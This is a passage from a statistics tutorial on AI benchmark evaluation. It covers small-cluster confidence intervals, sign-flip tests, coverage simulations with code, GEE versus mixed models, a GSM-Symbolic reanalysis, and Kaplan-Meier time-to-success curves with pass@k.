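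The leave-one-out results lead to a similar answer. Their range of 6.4 to 11.8 points shows that no single task produced the positive result, but it is not a confidence interval, because any two of the eight estimates share six tasks. To get a standard error from them, the jackknife sums their squared deviations from their average, multiplies by (n − 1)/n and takes the square root. This gives 3.9 points and a t interval of −0.6 to 18.0. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) reports Bruce Hansen's proof that a jackknife of this kind, used in linear regression, never underestimates the variance on average. *Cluster-robust jackknife and bootstrap inference for logistic regression models*, by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, warns that the usual sandwich estimator can be very unreliable for logistic regression and proposes the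 jackknife as one alternative.

In simulations, cluster bootstrap intervals also cover the true value too rarely. In one setting of *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), with about 30 texts per person, their coverage never reached 95% and was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With pass/fail outcomes, the interval can also have no width, because all resamples are identical if every outcome is a pass. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, even without clustering, the bootstrap interval for 15 pass/fail outcomes covered the true value only 69% of the time.

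Resampling can also give p-values that are too large. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied a cluster bootstrap to a logistic regression with 20 items as clusters and 84 outputs per item. For harmful answers, which were rare, the p-value for one effect was 0.025 from the standard test and 0.18 from the bootstrap. Some resamples contained almost no harmful answers, and their unstable standard errors distorted the comparison. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result. That choice is hard to justify, because the standard test tends to give p-values that are too small when clusters are few and the outcome is rare.

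### Flipping signs

The simplest check on WorkWorlds is the sign test, which uses only the direction of each task's difference. Seven of the eight tasks favour the experts' files. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of at least seven out of eight in the same direction would be 2 × (8 + 1)/256 = 0.07.

The sign test ignores the size of the differences, so it could have missed a real effect that the bootstrap detected. A sign-flip test uses the sizes. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the eight differences, and 20 of them give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 20/256 = 0.08. The result is still not significant, so the disagreement with the published interval comes mainly from the bootstrap's shortcuts.

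The methods make different assumptions:

- The bootstrap interval assumes that the spread of the eight tasks is a precise guide to the spread of all such tasks.
- The t interval allows for error in the estimated spread but assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed.
- The sign-flip test assumes that, without an average effect, differences would be symmetric around zero. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that this assumption is unavoidable when the number of clusters is small and fixed.
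- The sign test assumes only that positive and negative differences would be equally likely. It therefore tests the median difference rather than the average.

All four require independent tasks. In WorkWorlds, two pairs of tasks share an employee's role, and all eight tasks come from one company. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) shows that positive correlation between supposedly independent clusters makes the sign test reject too often, so even 0.07 may be too low.

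The pass-rate result is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence on *why* pass rates rose is stronger. Agents opened the documents they needed for 90.4% of criteria with the experts' files and for 72.8% with all the files. The difference was positive in seven tasks and zero in the eighth. The t interval for the average difference over tasks is about 8 to 26 points, and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.016.

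The wild cluster bootstrap extends sign flipping to regressions with several predictors. It fits the model without the effect under test, then repeatedly flips the signs of all residuals in randomly chosen clusters and refits the full model to the altered data. The p-value is the share of these refits with a t statistic at least as extreme as the one from the original data. With pass/fail outcomes, flipping residuals produces values that are neither passes nor failures, so for logistic regression MacKinnon and colleagues instead flip the sign of each cluster's contribution to the estimating equation. For a plain average of task differences, the wild cluster bootstrap is the same as the sign-flip test.

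*Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) found that standard tests reject too often with 5 to 30 clusters, and that bootstrapping the t statistic could reduce a 10% false-positive rate to the intended 5%. But *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* reports that the existing bootstrap methods perform poorly with fewer than 11 clusters. One limitation is that five clusters have only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.06 and no result can be significant at the 5% level.

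### How many clusters are enough

Many medical statisticians use a rule of thumb of 40 clusters for an uncorrected GEE. Kahan and colleagues still found slightly too many false positives with 70. Thompson and colleagues recommend corrections below 50 clusters, and their simplest t distribution, with clusters minus parameters as its degrees of freedom, worked well from 18. Lin suggests caution below roughly 20 clusters and treats results from fewer than five as essentially descriptive, while stressing that no single cut-off works everywhere. Together these results support a rough guide:

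| Independent clusters | Reasonable analysis |
|---|---|
| More than 50 | Sandwich variance, where a correction changes little |
| About 12 to 50 | Kauermann–Carroll with a t distribution |
| 6 to about 12 | One difference per item, with a t interval and a sign-flip test |
| 5 or fewer | Every item's result, without a significance test |

Small-sample corrections barely widen the interval when there are many clusters. Arslan used the Mancl–DeRouen correction with 480 blocks, where it enlarges the standard error by about 0.2%.

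These thresholds may not transfer well to AI evaluations. Thompson et al. and Sun et al. simulated intraclass correlations of at most 0.1, and Afiaz and Rahman went up to 0.3, but repeated runs of a language model often have correlations above 0.6. Simulating the planned design is therefore safer than relying on the thresholds.

### Simulating the planned design

A coverage simulation generates data for which the true effect is known, analyses them as planned, and counts how often the interval contains the truth:

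1. **Draw the items.** Give each item a random difficulty and a random effect of the condition, both on the log-odds scale. Adjust the spread of difficulty until the intraclass correlation matches earlier data. Try several spreads for the effect, because this has the most influence on the interval and is usually the least known.
2. **Calculate the truth.** Average the success rates in each condition over a very large number of simulated items.
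3. **Simulate the runs.** Use the planned number of items and runs, including any imbalance.
4. **Refit the planned analysis.** Include the correction, the reference distribution and the fallback for failed fits.
5. **Repeat and count.** Record the coverage, the average width of the interval and the share of failed fits.

According to Thompson and colleagues, a method with true coverage of 95% will usually show coverage between 93.6% and 96.4% across 1,000 simulated datasets. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) used the same approach to test a method for automating the grading of agents. It drew a random effect for each task, set the correlation to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8, and measured the true value on 150,000 new runs.

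The following code tests a design with eight items and five runs per condition:

```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
import statsmodels.api as sm
import statsmodels.formula.api as smf
from scipy.special import expit, logit
from scipy.stats import t

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
items, runs, sims = 8, 5, 1000

def draw_rates(n):
    difficulty = rng.normal(0, 2, n)
    effect = rng.normal(0.6, 0.8, n)
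    return expit(difficulty), expit(difficulty + effect)

a, b = draw_rates(1_000_000)
truth = logit(b.mean()) - logit(a.mean())
print("correlation:", a.var() / (a.mean() * (1 - a.mean())))

item = np.repeat(np.arange(items), 2 * runs)
condition = np.tile(np.repeat([0, 1], runs), items)
covered = 0
for _ in range(sims):
    a, b = draw_rates(items)
    p = np.where(condition == 1, b[item], a[item])
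    df = pd.DataFrame({"item": item, "condition": condition,
                       "success": rng.binomial(1, p)})
    fit = smf.gee("success ~ condition", "item", df,
                  family=sm.families.Binomial(),
                  cov_struct=sm.cov_struct.Independence()
                  ).fit(cov_type="bias_reduced")
    margin = t.ppf(0.975, items - 2) * np.asarray(fit.bse)[1]
    covered += abs(np.asarray(fit.params)[1] - truth) <= margin
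print("coverage:", covered / sims)
```

In statsmodels, "bias_reduced" is the Mancl–DeRouen correction. Changing it to "robust" and replacing the t multiplier with 1.96 shows what happens without either adjustment.

### What to change if coverage is poor

The easiest change is to the analysis. If the design is balanced, the evaluator can reduce each item to one difference and compute a t interval from those differences. In simulations by Kahan and colleagues, analysing one summary per cluster kept the false positive rate at about 5% even with six clusters. Removing unnecessary predictors and giving every item the same number of runs also help.

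A better analysis makes the interval honest but usually wider. To make it narrower, the evaluator needs more items. Suppose the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and run-to-run noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each task's measured difference:

| Design | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 tasks | 9.3 points |
| 8 tasks, twice as many runs | 8.9 points |
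| 8 tasks, unlimited runs | 8.4 points |
| 16 tasks, original number of runs per task | 6.0 points |

As with a single success rate, more runs reduce only the run-to-run noise. More tasks also make the variance estimate more reliable, which lowers the t multiplier.

In WorkWorlds, the experts cost about $1,600 per task, while the agents and grader cost about $26 per run. Extra runs on the same eight tasks would have been cheap but could not have settled the question. If the average and spread across the eight tasks were the true values, a study would need about 17 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result.

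New items help only if they are independent. Qiu notes that small-sample corrections still rely on the clusters in the sample. If a benchmark takes all its tasks on each subject from one source, no correction can estimate how much sources differ. An evaluator who cannot get more independent items can limit the claim to the tasks tested.

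## Population-averaged and item-specific effects: when a mixed model is the better tool

More clusters make a GEE more precise, but they don't change what its coefficients measure. A logistic GEE compares success rates averaged over items. An evaluator may instead want to know how much a condition changes the odds of success on a given item, and the usual tool for that is a logistic mixed model, which gives every item its own baseline:

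log(p_ij/(1 − p_ij)) = b₀ + b₁x_ij + u_i

Here p_ij is the chance that run j of item i succeeds, and x_ij is the condition, as before. The new term u_i, the random intercept, is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. The model assumes the u_i are normally distributed with mean 0, and the software estimates their variance. The coefficient b₁ is the item-specific effect, and the GEE's β₁ is the population-averaged effect.

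### Why the two effects differ

Suppose half the items have log-odds of success of −3 and the other half have +3, and a condition such as a better prompt adds 1 to every item's log-odds.

| Items | Without the condition | With it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (−3) | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| Easy (+3) | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| All | 50.0% | 55.1% | 5.1 |

The item-specific log odds ratio is 1, an odds ratio of 2.72. The log-odds are 0.20 at 55.1% and 0 at 50%, so the population-averaged log odds ratio is only 0.20, an odds ratio of 1.23. Both ratios are correct. The condition raises every item's log-odds by 1, but all the items are near 0% or 100%, where a given change in log-odds barely changes the probability. The odds ratios of 0.055 and 0.12 in the study of talked-out answers differed for the same reason, except that the researchers in that study knew which model and dataset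 each answer came from.

In percentage points, there is no conflict. The average of the changes on individual items and the change in the average are both 5.1 points.

A mixed model can also give the population average, but only if the analyst averages its predictions over the distribution of difficulty. Analysts often take a shortcut by setting u_i to zero and reporting the prediction for a "typical" item. In this example, the shortcut would give a rise from 50% to 73%, though no such item exists. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, simulated patients in 20 medical centres and found that the shortcut made predictions too extreme, while proper averaging did about as well as a GEE.

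### How large the gap is

If difficulty is normally distributed, a formula that Pavlou and colleagues credit to Zeger and co-workers gives the approximate relationship:

β₁ ≈ b₁/√(1 + 0.346 × variance of u_i)

The population-averaged effect is therefore closer to zero, and the gap grows with the spread of difficulty. This shrinkage, called attenuation, explains why the odds ratio for prestigious affiliations rose from 1.04 to 1.07 in the JAMA reanalysis. The reanalysis gave each abstract and affiliation its own baseline, so the higher ratio reflects an item-specific effect rather than a stronger bias. An intraclass correlation of 0.69 on the log-odds scale means a variance of 7.3, so the formula divides log-odds ratios by 1.9, which turns an odds ratio of 1.07 into 1.04.

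Standard errors shrink by roughly the same factor, so tests of whether there is any effect usually agree.

In Arslan's study of agent chains, the standard deviation between blocks was 4.1 to 7.8. At those values, the formula divides the block-specific log odds ratio by 2.6 to 4.7, so a log odds ratio of 1 becomes a population-averaged one of 0.38 to 0.21. These standard deviations are far larger than any at which Pavlou and colleagues tested the formula. Their highest intraclass correlation was 0.30, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.2, whereas Arslan's standard deviations correspond to correlations of 0.84 to 0.95.

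If difficulty is normally distributed, the formula still works tolerably there, giving an effect about 7% too large when the average success rate is near 50% and about 12% too small when it is near 10%. The shape of the distribution matters more. In the example with two types of item, the standard deviation is 3 and the formula gives 0.49, more than twice the true value of 0.20.

With such large spreads, the data also contain little information about the shape of the distribution across blocks. A block with log-odds of success of 6 throughout would show no failures in 120 episodes about three times in four, and a block with log-odds of 12 would almost never show a failure, so the data often can't distinguish the two. The estimate of the spread therefore relies on the assumed normal curve.

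### The case for GEE

The first argument for the population-averaged effect is that benchmarks report averages, and someone with a new task rarely knows in advance how hard it is for the model, so they usually need the average over items.

The other argument for a GEE is that it makes fewer assumptions. Hubbard, Ahern and colleagues (2010), in *To GEE or Not to GEE*, point out that many combinations of a difficulty distribution and an outcome model imply exactly the same observable data, so even an unlimited sample could not show which is right. A GEE doesn't need to choose between them. In their simulation, a predictor's effect varied between clusters, but the mixed model assumed it was constant. The mixed model's population average was biased even after proper averaging, while the GEE came close to the best simple approximation.

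Their main example is the effect of a neighbourhood's crime rate on how much its residents walk. The crime rate is the same for everyone in a neighbourhood, so the data contain no comparison within a neighbourhood, and the mixed model's estimate of that effect depends on its assumptions. AI evaluations usually run every item under every condition, which makes the item-specific effect directly observable. The objection is much weaker there, but it still applies fully to predictors that are fixed for each item, such as its subject or the time a human needs to complete it.

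Mixed models also assume that the predictors are unrelated to item difficulty. According to *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster*, violating this assumption can distort the usual relationship between the population-averaged and item-specific effects, so a departure from that relationship calls for investigation. The remedy Pavlou and colleagues describe is to add each item's average of the predictor to the regression.

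### The case for mixed models

A mixed model estimates effects for individual questions, which a GEE treats as a nuisance. Keller and colleagues at NIST fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They report that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for these models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Estimates for individual questions can also reveal faulty ones.

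The variance split helps in deciding whether to add repeated runs or new questions. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore add more precision on the logic task, while the table task has a greater need for new questions.

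NIST's mixed models gave estimates of accuracy on new questions that were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. In simulations, Keller and colleagues found that the method estimated this accuracy correctly. But NIST adds the condition that the model must be well specified, and narrower intervals on real benchmarks can't show that it was.

Mixed models are also valid under more kinds of missing data. Pavlou and colleagues note that the chance of a missing outcome can depend on both the predictors and the item's difficulty in a mixed model, but only on the predictors in a standard GEE. In the earlier example, where the evaluator reran only the failed items, an independence GEE gave 39%. A random-intercept model would give the true 50%, because it uses the first-run results to estimate which items are hard. It can't correct for the missing data if some items have no recorded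 runs.

Mixed models also handle unbalanced data well. When items differ in their mix of conditions, a mixed model gives more weight to comparisons within items, as an exchangeable GEE does. Because it is a complete model of the probabilities, it can't produce the impossible correlations that an exchangeable GEE can produce when success rates differ widely.

### Formulas or models?

Some evaluators calculate error bars from formulas without fitting any regression. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which Anthropic released in 2024, made this approach popular. In the talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025), who develop statistical software, call that paper statistically correct but "very myopic". They argue that established regression models already handle almost any kind of score and experimental design.

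Their example has 25 programming questions, three AI models and three runs of each, graded incorrect, partially correct or correct. An ordinal model with a random intercept for each question accounts for both the order of the grades and the correlation between answers to the same question. The odds of a better grade were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT 4.1 (95% interval 0.92 to 3.26, p = 0.156). A Bayesian version of the model gave a 92.3% probability that Claude was better. This is nearly the same evidence as the p-value, since 1 − 0.156/2 is 92.2%, although it sounds more decisive.

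The criticism is fair about scope but less so for simple comparisons, since Mandujano Reyes shows that a linear mixed model reproduces Miller's paired formula exactly when two models answer the same questions. The mixed model becomes worthwhile when there are more than two models, unequal numbers of runs or several predictors.

Random intercepts allow items to differ in difficulty but assume that every item responds equally to the condition, a weakness that Kuhn and Couch's example shares. In the version of the five-item example where model B did well on the items that model A failed, the combined totals are 4, 5, 6, 4 and 4 out of 8, which vary less than expected by chance. A random-intercept model would therefore estimate no difference in difficulty between items and treat all 40 runs as independent. Its standard error for the difference in success rates would be 0.155, compared with a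 clustered standard error of 0.385. In Mandujano Reyes's simulated data, the estimated variances also fell to zero and the fit no longer showed any clustering.

The solution is either to add a random slope, which lets the effect vary between items, or to compute the interval by resampling whole items. Random slopes need a good number of items and runs, and they make the model fit more likely to fail.

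### GSM-Symbolic re-examined

The original GSM-Symbolic study found that 25 language models did worse on rewritten versions of 100 school mathematics problems than on the originals, and interpreted this as a sign that the models don't truly reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models on the 100 originals and 50 variants of each. For each model, they fitted a mixed model with one random intercept for each original problem and its variants, and resampled whole problems 2,000 times to get intervals.

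The success rate fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for eight models. After a correction for testing 20 models, it remained significant only for Microsoft's small phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

These results weaken the claim about individual models but don't show that the other models were unaffected. Each model gave only 100 answers to original problems, and the p-values imply standard errors of roughly 3 to 4 points for most models. All eight significant falls were at least 6.9 points, and the largest non-significant one was 7.1. The test therefore had little chance of detecting a typical fall, and more variants of the same problems would hardly help. The 19 falls also aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence, because all the models answered the same problems.

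Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. When they added the sum of the base-10 logarithms of each problem's numbers to the regression, the fall was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In some of those four, though, the estimate barely changed. Gemma 2B's odds ratio went from 0.42 to 0.49, so larger numbers explain little of its fall. The evidence that arithmetic explains the fall is stronger for phi-2, whose fall persisted when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt but disappeared when they asked for Python code that would do the arithmetic.

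The published variances make it possible to check the attenuation formula on real data. The last column comes directly from the two success rates:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Variance of u_i | Item-specific log odds ratio | Population-averaged, by formula | Population-averaged, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 6.14 | −1.47 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 8.49 | −1.11 | −0.56 | −0.55 |
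| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 11.25 | −0.71 | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 6.53 | −0.87 | −0.48 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.0% | 87.6% | 17.39 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.24 |

The formula works well here, though it is slightly less accurate for the last two models, as theory predicts when success rates are low or high. For phi-2, the mixed model's odds ratio is 0.23 and the population-averaged odds ratio is 0.44. A reader who saw only the mixed model's figure might imagine a far larger fall than the 20 points that occurred.

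Resampling also changed which effects were significant. Długosz and colleagues first used the standard errors from a single fit. Across all their analyses, 14 of 132 effects were significant under one method but not the other, and 11 of the 14 were significant only with the single fit. Failed convergence may account for five of those.

### Choosing between them

If the question is how much a condition changes the success rate, a GEE is the better default, because it needs fewer assumptions and its standard errors allow for effects that vary between items. A mixed model is the better tool when the evaluator wants to:

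- estimate the difficulty of individual items or the consistency of repeated runs
- compare a condition's effect across benchmarks with different spreads of difficulty
- analyse data in which earlier results determined which items got more runs

The second case needs a mixed model because the same item-specific effect gives different population-averaged odds ratios on different benchmarks. An item-specific log odds ratio of 1 stays at 1 after averaging if all items are equally hard, but shrinks to 0.20 in the example above.

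Evaluators should report both effects whenever they publish an odds ratio and item difficulty varies widely, and should label each one. The difference in percentage points belongs beside them. In R, the following code fits a random-intercept model to the table from the earlier GEE example and averages its predictions over difficulty:

```r
library(lme4)

fit <- glmer(success ~ condition + (1 | item),
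             data = df, family = binomial)

b <- fixef(fit)
u <- rnorm(1e6, 0, attr(VarCorr(fit)$item, "stddev"))
mean(plogis(b[1] + b[2] + u)) - mean(plogis(b[1] + u))
```

Replacing `(1 | item)` with `(1 + condition | item)` adds a random slope, and the averaging step must then draw the slopes too.

In a balanced design, the averaged difference should be close to the GEE estimate. A large gap suggests that the difficulties are far from normal, that the effect varies between items, or that the fit is poor. The 2.5-point gap between Arslan's GEE and one of the mixed models for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a mild example of such a gap.

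## Building a time-to-success curve from attempts

GEEs and mixed models estimate how often an AI model succeeds. To estimate how soon it succeeds, the evaluator needs to know when each run first succeeded or, if it never did, how long it ran. The Kaplan-Meier method turns these records into a time-to-success curve. Before using it, the evaluator has to decide what to count, where to start counting and what qualifies as success.

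### The clock, the event and the reason for stopping

The time axis can be any quantity that accumulates until the event. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, notes that "time" need not be literal and gives the example of predicting how many newspapers a shop should stock. For AI agents, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* suggests counting edit-and-test cycles for a coding agent, actions for a browser agent and tool calls for a research agent. Tokens or dollars are better for comparing costs.

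Clock time is harder to interpret, since a run can be slow just because the model's provider is busy. UK AISI's Inspect software therefore also measures working time, which leaves out known waits such as those caused by rate limits. Working time can be too low, because it omits work that one part of an agent does while another part waits.

Some studies measure time by how long a human needs for the task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats an agent's failure as the event and assumes a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. A half-life of one hour means that the agent completes half of the tasks that take a human an hour. The half-life doesn't measure how long the agent takes.

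The curve also depends on when the clock starts. *MorpheusAI* (2026), in which agents built simulations of living tissue, gave each run four hours from the start of the agent process. If the sandbox failed before the agent started, or the model's provider had a fault, the researchers reran the task from scratch with the full four hours. Timeouts and invalid output counted as results and did not lead to a rerun. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents learn from failed attempts, also counts an attempt when the model's output is so malformed that no action reaches the environment.

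Studies differ in how finely they record why a run stopped. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) separates runs that hit a time limit, runs that hit a step limit, runs that submitted a wrong answer, and other or missing outcomes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) groups timeouts, exhausted step limits and crashes into one category, system-level failure. This is reasonable for a study of fault tolerance, but a time-to-success curve needs separate categories for runs that reached the limit and runs that crashed.

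Success at the last permitted attempt still counts as an observed success. The table needs a column for success as well as one for the last attempt, because a 6 in the attempt column could mean "solved at attempt 6" or "still unsolved after attempt 6".

### First success is not learning

A cumulative success curve can only stay level or rise, so a rising curve is not evidence that the agent is learning. Suppose an agent guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time. It has an 82% chance (1 − 0.75⁶) of succeeding at least once in six attempts, but only a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row within those six.

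The curve rises even if the agent gets worse. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that still has its failed attempts in its context, where they can mislead it. If the chance of success is p₀ at the first attempt and p₁ at each later one, the chance of success within K attempts is:

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1))

If the first failure lowers an agent's chance of success on each later attempt from 25% to 15%, the agent still succeeds within six attempts 67% of the time. Someone who saw only the curve rising from 25% to 67% might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned from its mistakes.

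*MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in agents that operate phones, uses the share of tasks solved within k attempts as its main indicator of long-term learning. The guessing agent would appear to learn on this measure, so an agent's score needs to be compared with the score it gets when retrying without memory.

Continuing after the first success measures learning more directly. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents tried each of 97 customer-service-style tasks four times, regardless of earlier results. The study reports the success rate at each attempt, which can rise only by chance if the agent has no memory. It also reports the hold rate, the chance that a task passed at one attempt is passed again at the next. The hold rate should also be compared with that of an agent without memory, because an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a hold rate of 100% without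 learning anything.

*SEAR* (2026) studied agents that control robots and found that three short attempts did as well as one long session when the model tended to succeed early. The long session did better only when a short attempt would have ended before the first success.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

Let h_k be the hazard at attempt k, the chance of success at that attempt if all earlier ones failed. An item is unsolved after attempt k only if it stayed unsolved at every attempt up to k. The share still unsolved is therefore a product:

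S(k) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_k)

Each hazard is conditional on the earlier failures, so this formula doesn't require attempts to be independent and also holds for agents with memory.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator estimates each hazard by an observed fraction. Let r_k be the number of runs at risk at attempt k, meaning runs that are still unsolved and make that attempt. If d_k of them succeed, the estimated hazard is d_k/r_k. A run that ends after two attempts counts only towards the first two fractions, so the estimate uses both observed attempts without assuming how later ones would have gone.

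Suppose an evaluator gives an agent up to three attempts at each of ten items, with one run per item. The agent solves three items at attempt 1 and one at attempt 2. A power cut then ends two of the six unsolved runs. The other four continue, and the agent solves one of them at attempt 3.

| Attempt | At risk | Solved | Hazard | Share unsolved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3/10 | 0.70 | 30% |
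| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1/7 | 0.70 × 6/7 = 0.60 | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.60 × 3/4 = 0.45 | 55% |

The agent would have solved an estimated 55% of the items within three attempts. Counting the two interrupted items as failures gives 5/10, or 50%, which is too low if the agent had any chance of solving either on attempt 3. Dropping them gives 5/8, or 62.5%, which is too high because it discards two items the agent had already failed twice.

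The 55% estimate assumes that the two interrupted items had the same one-in-four chance of being solved at attempt 3 as the items that continued, which adds half a solved item to the five observed. This assumption is reasonable if a power cut interrupted the runs, but not if the evaluator stopped them because they looked hopeless. The true share for these ten items could be between 50% and 70%, depending on how the two interrupted items would have turned out.

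An off-by-one error in the data table would undo the correction. If the evaluator recorded the interrupted runs as ending at attempt 3 instead of attempt 2, six runs would appear to be at risk at attempt 3. The hazard would be 1/6 and the estimate would fall back to 50%.

The curve ends at the last observed attempt. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents combine clinical evidence, shows how many runs can still finish after being cut off. With a cap of 40 messages, 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer. The researchers repeated the affected items with a cap of 80 for the three agents that most often hit the original cap. Of the 42 runs that the original cap had cut off, 15 finished within 40 messages when repeated, 20 finished but needed more, and 7 hit the new cap. Most of these runs were evidently not permanently stuck, although finishing here means submitting an answer,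 correct or not, and the repeat also changed other settings.

### The standard error, and why repeated runs need a bootstrap

The usual standard error for a Kaplan-Meier curve comes from Greenwood's formula:

variance of S(k) = S(k)² × Σ d_j/(r_j(r_j − d_j))

The sum runs over attempts 1 to k. *Introduction to Survival Analysis* derives the formula by treating the number of runs that stay unsolved at each attempt as an independent binomial count. The estimated hazard at attempt j then has variance h_j(1 − h_j)/r_j. Taking logarithms turns the product for S(k) into a sum, and attempt j contributes about h_j/(r_j(1 − h_j)) to the variance of that sum. Replacing h_j with d_j/r_j gives the terms in the formula, and multiplying by S(k)² converts the variance of log S(k) to the variance of S(k).

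For the ten items:

0.45² × (3/70 + 1/42 + 1/12) = 0.45² × 0.15 = 0.030

The standard error is √0.030, or 0.17, and the 95% interval for the share solved is 21% to 89%. The default method in R's survival package, which calculates the interval on the logarithm of the unsolved share, gives 4% to 79%. The large gap between these two standard methods suggests that ten items are too few for either approximation.

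Greenwood's formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so it fails when the evaluator runs each item several times. Suppose the agent makes ten runs of each item and, in the extreme case, all ten are identical. Every count in the table becomes ten times as large, and the curve doesn't change. The extra runs add no information about other items, but Greenwood's standard error falls from 0.17 to 0.055.

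A cluster bootstrap, which here means resampling whole items and recalculating the curve each time, avoids this error. The following code does this for the share solved by a given attempt:

```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

runs = pd.DataFrame({
    "item":    range(10),
    "attempt": [1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3],
    "solved":  [1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0],
})

def share_solved(runs, limit):
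    unsolved = 1.0
    for k in range(1, limit + 1):
        at_risk = (runs.attempt >= k).sum()
        if at_risk == 0:
            return 1.0 if unsolved == 0 else np.nan
        solved = ((runs.attempt == k) & (runs.solved == 1)).sum()
        unsolved *= 1 - solved / at_risk
    return 1 - unsolved

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
items = [rows for _, rows in runs.groupby("item")]
n = len(items)
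draws = [
    share_solved(pd.concat([items[i] for i in rng.integers(n, size=n)]), 3)
    for _ in range(2000)
]
print(share_solved(runs, 3), np.nanstd(draws))
```

The "attempt" column holds each run's last attempt. The first number printed is 0.55. The second should be close to Greenwood's 0.17, because each item here has only one run. With several runs per item, it would usually differ from Greenwood's. A few resamples may contain no run that reached attempt 3, and the code leaves those out.

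The right cluster may be larger than an item, as in a GEE. Bai and colleagues used 640 cases from MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. The cases came from only 64 types of task, so the researchers resampled the types.

### One budget for every run, and the link to pass@k

If every run has the same attempt limit and ends only at success or at that limit, the Kaplan-Meier curve equals the observed share solved by each attempt, because each numerator in the product cancels the next denominator. In the example, no run had been interrupted by attempt 2, so the unsolved share is 7/10 × 6/7 = 6/10. Greenwood's formula also reduces to the usual variance of a proportion, p(1 − p)/n.

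The full method is needed when runs end at different points on the clock, which can happen even if all runs have the same limits. Suppose the clock counts steps, but each run also has a time limit of one hour. One run may reach 80 steps in that hour and another only 30, so they are censored at different step counts.

Whatever the method, the denominator should include the items the agent never solved. *EmailBench* (2026) gave eight model configurations up to 15 rounds on each of 206 office tasks. GPT-5 achieved 40 of its 43 successes (93%) by round five, the highest share of any configuration. It therefore looks fastest if we consider only successes, but it solved the fewest tasks. By round five, it had solved 19% of all tasks, compared with 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

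*EmailBench* also warns that such curves do not predict results under a smaller budget. The 30% at round five comes from runs with 15 rounds available, and an agent with only five might work differently. The warning applies especially when agents can see their budget, as in *MorpheusAI*, where they could check the remaining time whenever they liked.

Many benchmarks report pass@k instead of a curve. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the chance that at least one of k attempts, drawn at random from the n attempts on an item, succeeds. If c of the n succeeded, the estimate for that item is:

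pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent solves an item in one of three attempts, pass@1 is 1/3, pass@2 is 2/3 and pass@3 is 1. A cumulative success curve for the same item jumps from 0 to 1 at the successful attempt. Averaging that curve over every possible order of the attempts gives pass@k.

When every attempt is a fresh run under the same conditions, the curve at attempt k and pass@k estimate the same quantity. Pass@k is usually more precise because it doesn't depend on the order of the attempts, but the evaluator has to run all n attempts even after a success. When the agent remembers earlier attempts, their order matters, so the evaluator should use the curve. Papers can use the name "pass@k" for either estimate, so readers need to check which one is meant. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software tasks, defines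 pass@k by the recorded order of attempts, but its published pass@2 averages over all pairs of attempts.

Neither quantity measures reliability. *Bank-World* (2026) had agents try 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one setting, Claude Opus solved 17 tasks at least once, so pass@8 was 68%. It solved only 6 on all eight attempts, so pass^8, the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds, was 24%. For a bank, pass^8 is probably more relevant.

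### The restricted mean

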